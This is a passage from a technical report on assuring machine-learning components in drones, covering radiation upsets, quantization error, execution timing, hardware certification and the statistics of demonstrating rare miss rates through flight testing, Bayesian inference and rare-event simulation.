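| Running the network twice | Most upsets during one run | Flipped weights that both runs read | Twice the computing time |
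| Watchdog timer | Hangs and crashes | Wrong outputs | Time to restart |

The extra crashes with error-correcting memory occur because the chip stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it can't repair. For a drone, a crash of the program is often better than a wrong answer, because a watchdog can detect only the crash. A watchdog is a timer that restarts the computer when the program stops sending regular signals. The restart has to be quick, but the accelerator in the beam test took 38 seconds to boot and warm up. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 570 metres in that time, so it needs a way to hover or land without its main computer.

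To range-check activations, developers record the largest values each layer produces in normal use, and the flight code clips anything larger. This works well against bit flips in the exponents of floating-point numbers, but less well in 8-bit arithmetic, where a wrong value may still fall within the normal range.

Running the network twice on a fully loaded computer would cut the number of images of an obstacle that the illustrative drone can process from 12 to 6. Extra computers avoid the delay but add weight and use more power. Hsiao and colleagues estimated that a small DJI Spark's flights would take 1.91 times as long with triplicated hardware as with the researchers' software protection, compared with 1.06 times for a larger drone.

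Upsets account for only 1,000 of the illustrative computer's 5,000 FIT, so perfect protection against them would cut the total by a fifth. Error-correcting memory, regular checks of the weights and a watchdog are still worth including because they add little overhead. After that, better cooling and mounting would probably reduce the failure rate more than running the network a second time.

### From trained model to flight code

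A computer in perfect order can still run a slightly different network from the one that developers trained. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, but some low-power chips accept only 8-bit integers. *Physics at the Edge* (2026) describes one such chip, Google's Edge TPU, which performs up to 4 trillion operations per second on about 2 watts. Developers must therefore quantize the network, replacing each value $x$ with an integer

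$$q = \operatorname{round}(x/s) + z,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $z$ is the integer that represents zero. They can do this after training or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

If quantization rounds detection scores to the nearest 0.02, a score of 0.509 becomes 0.50, and a detector that reports obstacles only above 0.505 misses this one. Such misses barely affect average accuracy, but one extra miss per 1,000 encounters is alone ten times the illustrative limit.

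Keeping floating-point numbers doesn't guarantee identical results either, because the order of additions affects the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. Compilers and graphics libraries reorder additions to save time, and some chips round once instead of twice when they multiply and then add.

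*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail for specifying a network. Level 0 contains only the mathematics. Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens when a value exceeds its range, and level 2 fixes the order of every operation. Level 3 assigns operations to particular hardware and sets the rounding rules, so that a matching implementation gives outputs identical to the last bit. Exact matching takes a lot of work, partly because training software changes regularly.

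Their alternative is to allow a limited difference. Let $f$ be the correct output, $f_1$ the trained network's output and $f_2$ the flight version's. For any input,

$$|f-f_2| \le |f-f_1| + |f_1-f_2|.$$

If the error limit is 1.0 and the trained network's largest error is 0.55, the flight version may differ from it by up to 0.45. Developers repeat this calculation for every performance measure and keep the smallest margin. A trained network that only just meets its requirements leaves no margin, so the flight version would have to match it exactly.

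Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, tried this on one network that estimates a helicopter's weight and another that estimates the loads on it. The table gives the largest difference between the trained network and each implementation.

| Number format | Weight network (limit 0.008) | Load network (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
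| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| bfloat16 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The two failures at 0.01 look wrong, since the limit is 0.015, unless the researchers truncated the figures to one significant digit. Either way, moving to an embedded processor made almost no difference, while shortening the numbers used up the margin well before they reached 8 bits. A detector may tolerate less precise numbers than these networks, because its output changes only when a score crosses a threshold, but its developers would have to show this.

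Translation between software tools can also introduce mistakes. Valot and colleagues used ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and found that it leaves some operations incompletely defined. The weight network also used a layer type that none of the code generators they considered supported, so they rebuilt the network by hand in another tool.

Comparing the two versions doesn't require labels, so large tests are practical. The illustrative drone's developers could run both on recorded flights and count the obstacles that only the trained version reports. If there were fewer than one of these per 100,000 encounters, the conversion would add less than 1e-5 to the miss probability. Under EASA's objective IMP-08, developers repeat the measurement on the labelled test set. Valot and colleagues think this may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation.

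### Finishing on time

A correct detection does not help if it arrives too late for the drone to brake, so engineers need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on its hardware. Most vision networks perform the same operations for every image, so their timing is easier to predict than that of much other software. Post-processing time varies more because cluttered scenes produce more candidate detections to sort.

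Shared memory is the harder problem. On a multicore chip, a video encoder on one core can delay the detector on another by competing for the same memory. The illustrative drone has 1.2 seconds to process 12 images, or 100 milliseconds each. If interference raises the time per image to 130 milliseconds, the drone finishes only nine. Assuming it still needs six detections and misses each image independently with probability 0.11, its chance of missing the obstacle rises from about 1e-4 to 1.2e-2. A test on stored images would not reveal the problem, because the network's accuracy on each image hasn't changed.

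Engineers can measure execution time while deliberately flooding the memory with requests from other cores, but the longest measured time may not be the longest possible. Calculating a firm bound requires details of the chip that manufacturers often keep confidential. Limiting the other cores' memory traffic makes the timing more predictable but sacrifices some of the performance the designer chose the chip for.

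### What DO-254 asks of commercial chips

DO-254 is the hardware counterpart of DO-178C. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) and EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* recognise it and add objectives for commercial chips. The FAA's version covers hardware at levels A to C on type-certificated aircraft, so it may not cover a drone that flies under SORA without a type certificate.

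The FAA classes any chip with multiple processor cores or graphics processing as complex, which includes most computers able to run a detector. It accepts that verifying every configuration of such a chip is impractical and that buyers usually can't see the design data, so it asks applicants to control how they select the chip and to track the manufacturer's changes. They must also assess known defects, justify any use outside the datasheet's limits and verify the functions they use. The aircraft's safety assessment covers the chip's failure modes, including any that could affect several functions at once.

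None of these objectives produces a FIT value, and the FAA's guidance explicitly excludes radiation effects. Some of the most relevant objectives apply only at levels A and B, while the draft standard for learned components goes no higher than level C. At levels A and B, applicants must show that unused functions can't interfere with the ones in use, and must protect critical settings from accidental changes. A drone designer should consider both at level C too. An upset in a setting that limits another core's memory traffic could slow the detector for the rest of the flight without corrupting any weight or activation.

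## How much testing would demonstrate the target

Engineers can roughly estimate the failure rate of the example drone's computer from parts data and beam tests. No handbook lists miss rates for trained networks, so engineers have to put obstacles in front of the detector and count the misses to check that it stays within its limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters.

### Testing without a miss

Suppose the detector misses each obstacle independently with probability $q$. The chance that it gets through $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $q$ is below a limit $r$, testers need enough encounters that a detector exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

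$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. For a limit of 1e-4, the detector must handle 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every ten hours, that takes 300,000 flight hours, or about a year for 100 drones flying eight hours a day. The same rule applies to rates per hour. Demonstrating the drone's overall limit of 1e-4 crashes per hour takes 30,000 hours without a crash, and this also applies in a durability-and-reliability programme like the FAA's.

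A 95% confidence level means that at most 5% of inadequate detectors would pass the test. If a company tested 100 detectors that each only just exceeded the limit, about five would pass. The confidence level doesn't mean that the detector has a 95% chance of meeting its limit.

Many good detectors fail, too. One that misses one obstacle in 20,000 is twice as good as the limit but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. Testers can be more forgiving if they plan a longer test. To allow one miss, they need the value of $m = nr$ that satisfies

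$$e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05,$$

which is about 4.74, or roughly 47,000 encounters. Allowing two misses takes about 63,000.

| True miss probability | Chance of no misses in 30,000 | Chance of at most one in 47,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 5% | 5% |
| 5e-5 | 22% | 31% |
| 1e-5 | 74% | 92% |

Testers have to choose the test plan before they start. If they aim for 30,000 encounters without a miss and extend the test to 47,000 only after seeing one, a detector whose miss rate is right at the limit has two chances to pass, and it will pass about 7.6% of the time. Each further extension raises that figure.

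The drone has nothing in its way for most of the 300,000 hours, so testers could save time by flying it from one obstacle to the next. At two minutes per encounter, 30,000 encounters take 1,000 flight hours. The obstacles would have to differ from one another and occur in the same proportions as in real use, and setting them up would probably cost more than the flying. This shortcut doesn't work for false alarms, which mostly occur in clear air, or for a learned controller, which is always in use. A controller that is allowed to leave the flight envelope once in 100,000 hours still needs 300,000 hours of test flight.

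### The limit for ultra-high reliability

Under the rule, demonstrating a rate of 1e-9 per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. At NASA, Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy being tested, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

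They also examined two methods that seem to avoid the need for so much testing. The first, a reliability growth model, records how the failure rate falls as programmers fix errors, then extrapolates the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining error is rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

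The other option is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for software that rarely receives an input. If an input arrives once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough on average to see a failure at the target rate. This approach would save no time for a flight controller that reads ten inputs per second. An obstacle detector is between the two, because it processes images continuously but rarely encounters an obstacle. Someone would still have to record 30,000 encounters, but a computer could then replay them in about ten hours.

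Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of completing another 1,000. A failure-free record supports predictions over a period of about its own length, and a billion-hour claim extends far beyond any record a manufacturer could collect. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that very high reliability is often harder to demonstrate than to achieve.

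According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the limits testing can establish are too loose for avionics.

Software that fails once in a million hours has about a 90% chance of running for 100,000 hours without failure, and software that fails once in a billion hours has a nearly 100% chance. A record of 100,000 failure-free hours therefore favours the better software by only 1.1 to 1, and no statistical method can extract more from it. However, the figure of 3 billion hours also depends on ignoring everything known about the system before the test. An assessor who has good reasons to expect a reliable system needs less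 test evidence.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Bayesian inference combines such expectations with test results. The assessor writes down a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Nobody can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice in the prior can determine the answer.

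Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the detector meets a certain design goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from systems such as nuclear protection software to self-driving cars, which can be expected to have some failures.

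Let $\varepsilon$ be a design goal stricter than the limit $r$, and $\theta$ the assessor's confidence before the test that the detector meets the goal. In the least favourable case, a detector that meets the goal only just does so, because a better one would be more likely to produce a clean record. A detector that doesn't meet it is only just over the limit, because a worse one would be more likely to reveal itself. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector meets its limit is therefore at least

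$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-r)^n}.$$

Setting this to 95% gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{r-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

Suppose the illustrative detector's developers aimed for one miss in 100,000 encounters, ten times better than the limit:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Clean encounters needed | Flight hours |
|---|---|---|
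| 10% | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

At 90% prior confidence, the test is less than a third as long as the 3/r rule requires, but a sceptical assessor needs a longer test than the rule does. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a car's fatality rate is no worse than a human driver's, the ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human, and 476 million with 10%. A failure-free record of any length cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor has not stated how likely the detector is to be better than that goal.

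The last row of the table shows the danger of relying on prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the target is met needs no testing, even if there is little evidence for that confidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of earlier systems, backed by similar evidence, that turned out to be free of safety-relevant faults after long use. The assessor then lowers that share to account for doubts about the records, and may raise it after successful simulation. Zhao and colleagues expect the strongest case to come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A conventional backup sensor may therefore strengthen the case for the drone as a whole, but not for the detector. For the detector alone, 90% confidence would mean that nine out of ten comparable detectors eventually prove to miss fewer than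 one obstacle in 100,000, and nobody seems to have such a record.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, would also draw on independent tests, robustness analyses and formal interviews with experts, which analysts have used in nuclear risk assessment. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) discusses how often expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents turn out to be wrong. If a regulator thinks one such analysis in five is wrong, a design analysis alone can't justify more than about 80% confidence, and the detector would need 17,000 encounters to demonstrate the target. Assessors must also avoid using the same flights both to justify the prior and as the test.

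Even with high prior confidence, the 1e-9 target takes too long to demonstrate by testing. With 90% prior confidence in meeting a goal of 1e-10, the method still requires 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years. At 94% prior confidence, it requires about 24,000 years. Testing becomes practical only when prior confidence is already almost 95%, and by then it adds hardly any confidence.

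### What one miss does to the prior

A single miss increases the required testing more under this method than under the ordinary one. The calculation now needs a lower limit on the detector's possible miss rate, because the least favourable assumption is that a detector meeting its goal would be almost perfect, which makes a miss strong evidence that this detector does not meet it. If the lowest achievable rate is one miss in 10 million encounters, the requirement at 90% prior confidence rises from 8,300 encounters to about 77,000. If the lowest rate is one in a billion, it rises to about 123,000. The ordinary requirement rises only from 30,000 to 47,000.

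These results depend heavily on a lower bound that has little evidence behind it. A company that relies on a favourable prior should therefore decide before the test what it would do after one miss. Zhao and colleagues consider a manufacturer that keeps its prior and blames bad luck. With a learned detector, developers can usually look at the images before drawing that conclusion, and if the miss has an obvious repeatable cause, they should fix it rather than continue test flights.

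Salako and Muhammad found that the amount of testing needed after a failure also depends on how companies record it. They studied a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They calculated that if the log records only that a failure occurred, a moderate amount of further failure-free operation restores 95% confidence. No amount is enough if the log records the type of failure and the assessor has set a lower bound only on the total failure rate, because a monitor that meets its goal might never fail in that particular way, so a single such failure rules it out. Setting a small lower bound for each type makes it possible to regain 95% confidence, but in one case this takes about 1,000 times as many failure-free decisions as when the log omits the type. Drone operators should therefore record missed obstacles and false alarms separately, even when they only need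 a combined rate.

### Weighting test results by the operating profile

An assessor can also divide encounters into conditions, test each one and weight the results by the operating profile. The table does this for the illustrative drone, using the three conditions from the start of the report. The bounds now assume that the detector passed every test. They come from the 3/r rule or, for the nine wires, its exact version.

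| Condition | Share of encounters | Clean tests | 95% upper bound on misses | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 97% | 73,000 | 4.1e-5 | 4.0e-5 |
| Low sun | 2.99% | 3,000 | 1.0e-3 | 3.0e-5 |
| Wires against trees | 0.01% | 9 | 0.28 | 2.8e-5 |
| Total | 100% | 76,009 | | 9.8e-5 |

Dividing the test lengthens it from 30,000 encounters to 76,000, and guarantees only 85% confidence in the total, because each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. But if the profile changes, the company can add tests for the affected encounters and keep the rest. For example, if wires against trees become one encounter in 100, nine clean tests are far too few, but about 1,000 would reduce the weighted bound for those encounters to 3e-5.

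Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take this much further by dividing the input space into cells and weighting each cell's error rate by the probability that the next input falls in it. They make the cells smaller than the distance between the closest examples with different correct answers, so that each cell should have a single correct answer. They estimate the weights by smoothing the distribution of collected data, and the error rates by testing random inputs within each cell. The input space for images has far too many cells, so they compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the weights from those numbers and test only a random sample of regions. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs.

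The method assumes that the collected data follow the operating profile, that inputs within a cell are equally likely and that the cell estimates are independent. More worryingly, it treats the network's own majority answer as correct in any cell with no labelled data, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell scores as nearly perfect there.

Their results on three artificial datasets suggest that this matters:

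| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test data follow the operating profile, both columns estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. Instead, the test error is nearly ten times the other estimate where data are sparse and only 1.5 times where they are dense. This would be expected if the network's own outputs are used to judge it where test data are missing, although small test sets could also contribute. The published upper bound for the main example, 0.4899%, is barely above the estimate. Dong and colleagues' formula gives about 0.9%, unless the column they label as variance contains standard deviations.

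Their approach is still useful for finding out how small disturbances to known images affect a network, and it gives common images more weight than rare ones. For the illustrative drone, the main danger is a kind of wire that nobody photographed, and the method can't supply the correct answer for it.

### Certificates from random disturbances

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators use statistics of this kind directly, in a two-stage certificate. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, then estimate whether a network meets that limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals, so an authority could test a supplier's model without seeing its design. Publishing the acceptable probability would also make explicit a value judgement about risk that many AI rules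 leave unstated.

RoMA randomly disturbs many copies of one input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores are normally distributed, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a set confidence threshold. gRoMA repeats this for randomly selected inputs from one category, averages the results and bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality.

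RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate probabilities too small to observe directly, and this is its weakest step. Suppose one disturbance in 5,000 causes a miss for a reason unrelated to the others, such as a reflection that lines up with a wire. A sample of 1,000 disturbances has an 82% chance of containing no such case, and the normal curve may fit that sample perfectly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores aren't always normally distributed. They also cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks, in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. If that means one percentage point, the error could be 100 times the illustrative limit.

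As Levy and Perl describe it, gRoMA runs only on inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so it would leave out every obstacle that the detector misses in the original image. The assessor would have to add those misses separately. At a limit of 1e-4, Hoeffding's inequality also requires an impractically large sample, as it would with Pai's method. The proposal may suit authorities that accept failure rates of a few percent, but it doesn't demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000 with less testing than counting encounters would.

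### How testers miscount

All these methods depend on the number of independent trials, which is easy to overstate. A claim of 30,000 trials without a miss would support a limit of 1e-4 if they were all independent. The following table shows what the evidence actually supports.

| What happened | Limit supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The trials were images, 12 from each of 2,500 encounters | 1.2e-3 |
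| The drone met the same 300 obstacles 100 times each | As weak as 1e-2 |
| The developers tested 20 versions and reported one that passed | 2e-4 |
| A condition is 100 times as common in service as in the test | As weak as 1e-2 |

Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the monitor, rather than each camera sample, as one trial, and accept that even successive decisions may be related. They find that if the assessor has any doubt that trials are independent, a growing record without failures first raises confidence and eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failures starts to suggest that the system has been operating in easy conditions, which provides little evidence about hard ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies cases in which confidence approaches certainty only after the tester has seen some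 failures, presumably because they show how failures cluster. For the drone, varying the obstacles, sites and light is better than repeating a convenient course.

The figure for 20 versions assumes that developers tried all of them without learning from the results. To restore the original limit, they would need about 60,000 failure-free encounters for the version they choose.

If a change in profile makes no condition more than 100 times as common, the miss probability can't rise more than a hundredfold. But the detector could miss everything in a condition absent from the original profile, and the clean record provides no evidence about that condition.

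Strictly, encounters with the old network don't count as evidence for an updated one, because retraining can create a miss where there was none. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates. Zhao and colleagues allow partial credit if the assessor can put a probability on the new version being at least as good as the old one. Suppose the illustrative drone's old detector completed the 8,300 clean encounters it needed at 90% prior confidence. Under their formula, an assessor who is 99% sure that the update did no harm needs about 2,400 clean encounters with the new version. One who is 80% sure needs about 22,000, which is more than a new detector would need if its design alone justified 90% confidence. The same formula applies to a move to another city, with confidence that the new city is no harder replacing confidence in the update.

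A company that retrains its detector every month would therefore have to fly 24,000 to 220,000 hours between releases, even if it can build on the old record. Staged encounters could reduce those hours, but only if the company prepares them in advance and keeps them away from the people who train the network.

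## Finding and estimating rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can test a drone against 30,000 obstacles without building any of them or damaging a real drone. They use simulators both to find failures they can fix and to estimate how often failures will occur, and these tasks need different methods. A search that steers the simulation towards crashes is a good way to find one, but the share of its runs that end in a crash doesn't estimate the crash rate.

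### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation rarely makes a good system fail, while a search for any failure at all tends to produce absurd ones, such as a hurricane-force gust just above the ground. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it for a simulator that advances in short steps. At each step, a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft, has a probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ that depends on the current state $s_t$. The search tries to solve

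$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure at time } T.$$

The search program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the reward is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$. These rewards sum to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so likelier sequences receive a higher total. At the end, the program receives a bonus if the system failed and otherwise a penalty proportional to the miss distance. The penalty steers the search from wide misses towards near ones.

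If gusts are independent and normally distributed, a gust of $k$ standard deviations lowers the logarithm of the sequence's probability density by $k^2/2$ compared with calm air. One gust of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while three gusts of two standard deviations lower it by 6. If either sequence would crash the drone, the search ranks the three weaker gusts higher because their density is about seven times greater.

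The method works without access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues had only compiled software, so their program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the program can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation from there, and engineers can replay every failure it finds.

The tested system was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. ACAS X isn't a neural network, although researchers have trained networks to imitate a version of it. A simulated encounter counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Plain random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same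 computing time.

Several of the two-aircraft failures occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and an instruction to hold the same vertical rate, so they converged without separating in height. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

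The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near-collision and the program then chose the disturbances. Lee and colleagues cite an actual estimate from simulations of about 6 million encounters, in which a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7e-4 per encounter, compared with 2.2e-4 for TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. On a different set of 100,000 encounters, the same prototype's probability was 1.9e-2, over 100 times higher, so the choice of encounters affected the result far more than the choice of system.

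The search also can't show that a system is safe. It may find no failure because none is possible from that starting position or because the search wasn't good enough. The method is more useful for comparing two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search program when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and, in a second search, 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A drone company could use the same approach to look for obstacles that its old detector reported but a retrained one misses.

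### Competitions to make a drone crash

Since 2024, software-testing researchers have competed to build tools that place obstacles where a simulated drone will come dangerously close to them. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, a vision-based add-on to the PX4 autopilot. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) describe the first edition in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. Each tool could run 200 simulations per mission and place up to four boxes, as long as a flyable route remained. A flight earned five points if the drone came within 25 centimetres of a box, two within a metre and one within 1.5 metres. The organisers gave higher scores to tests with fewer boxes and shorter flights. They ran each test five times because the same layout doesn't always produce the same flight. WOGAN-UAV won with 53.7 points, just ahead of TUMB with 52.0. Surrealist, the existing tool used as a baseline, scored 9.7.

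In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), Shrinah, Bennett and Eder recalculated the scores from all three years on three missions and added a later tool of their own. The best of the original 2025 entrants was an earlier tool by two of the three researchers, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). This tool puts one box in the drone's path and a second at right angles to the first, which forces the drone into an S-shaped turn close to both. The table gives their figures for 2026. A test is critical if it brings the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, and a lower overall rank value is better.

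| Tool | Critical tests among those evaluated | Variety of flight paths on the three missions | Overall rank value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' later tool | 58 of 60 | 2.7, 1.4, 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 23.3, 14.4, 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0, 2.7, 4.3 | 9.75 |

Twenty close calls on nearly the same path may all have the same cause, so a developer looking for separate faults might learn more from TLQD's 21 critical tests than from the 58 in the row above.

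The tool by Shrinah and colleagues saves simulation time by using a small neural network to predict how close the drone will come to the boxes. It runs the full simulator only on layouts that look dangerous. Of 900 such simulations, 42% were critical, compared with about 10% of the random layouts used to train the network. Including the 2,716 simulations that produced the training data, the share falls to about 18%, so the network is most worthwhile if testers reuse it on many missions. However, its predictions are less accurate on missions unlike the one it was trained on, where the typical error rose from 0.5 metres to as much as 1.46 metres, almost as large as the threshold for a critical test.

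These results show how well search tools work, but they provide little evidence about learned detectors. According to Tessolve's *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), PX4-Avoidance plans its path with a conventional algorithm. The obstacles are still boxes, although Khatiri and colleagues hoped to add trees, wind and lighting. The call for the 2026 edition, ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, mentions only object size and placement as things a tool can change.

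### The cost of a plain estimate

To estimate a failure probability $p$, engineers can draw $N$ encounters at random from the operating profile, simulate them and count the failures. The standard deviation of the result, divided by $p$, gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

For a relative error of 10%, the expected number of failures, $Np$, must be 100. At a failure probability of 1e-4, that takes about a million runs. The 3/r rule requires only 30,000 failure-free encounters for the same probability, because it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

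If each run takes a minute, a million runs take almost two years on one computer or a week on 100, which is practical for the illustrative detector. At a failure probability of 1e-9 per run, the same precision would take 100 computers about 1,900 years, so engineers need a method that produces failures more often.

### Making failures common and weighting them

Importance sampling draws encounters from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change afterwards. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ in the operating profile and $g(x)$ its probability in the simulation. Each failure then counts with a weight:

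$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{g(x)}.$$

In the three-condition example from the start of the report, wires against trees make up one encounter in 10,000, and the detector always misses them. Suppose the engineers make them one encounter in ten. Each miss then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 1e-3, and the estimate is still 0.1 × 1e-3 = 1e-4 on average. Because all the failures have the same weight, the relative error depends only on how many there are:

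$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,N}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A relative error of 10% now takes 900 runs instead of a million.

The saving in runs depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the detector also misses one low-sun encounter in 100, and the engineers don't know this. Low sun makes up 2.99% of encounters, so the true miss probability is about 4e-4. To leave more runs for the wires, the engineers reduce low sun to one simulated encounter in 1,000. Their 900 runs then have a 99% chance of containing no low-sun miss. In that case they will report a miss probability of about 1e-4, with an error of 10%, when the true value is four times as high. The results would not reveal the mistake, because the engineers calculate the error from the same runs, which include no low-sun misses.

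In the remaining 1% of cases, a low-sun miss appears with a weight of about 30, and the estimate jumps to more than 3%. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but a company normally runs the study once. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that it isn't hard to find cases where importance sampling does much worse than plain sampling.

A sensible precaution is to draw half the runs from the original profile, so that no weight can exceed two. This prevents an unexpected miss from dominating the estimate, but the engineers still have to observe one in their runs. In this example, they would need about 19,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a low-sun miss, which is far fewer than a million but over 20 times the 900 that seemed sufficient.

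### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't require engineers to choose a new distribution. They need a measure $c$ of how close a run has come to failure, with smaller values closer, and a series of thresholds $\varepsilon_1 > \varepsilon_2 > \dots > \varepsilon_K$, the last of which is failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) writes the probability as a product:

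$$\Pr(c < \varepsilon_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(c < \varepsilon_k \mid c < \varepsilon_{k-1}),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is infinite. The simulator copies the runs that pass one threshold and continues the copies with different random disturbances to see how many pass the next. Four stages that each have a 10% chance give 1e-4. With $N$ runs per stage, the squared relative errors add up to $4 \times 9/N$, so an overall error of 10% takes 3,600 runs per stage.

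| Method | Runs for a 10% error at 1e-4 | What the engineers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,000,000 | The operating profile |
| Importance sampling | 900 | The profile and where the failures are |
| Splitting in four stages | 14,400 | The profile and a good measure of closeness to failure |

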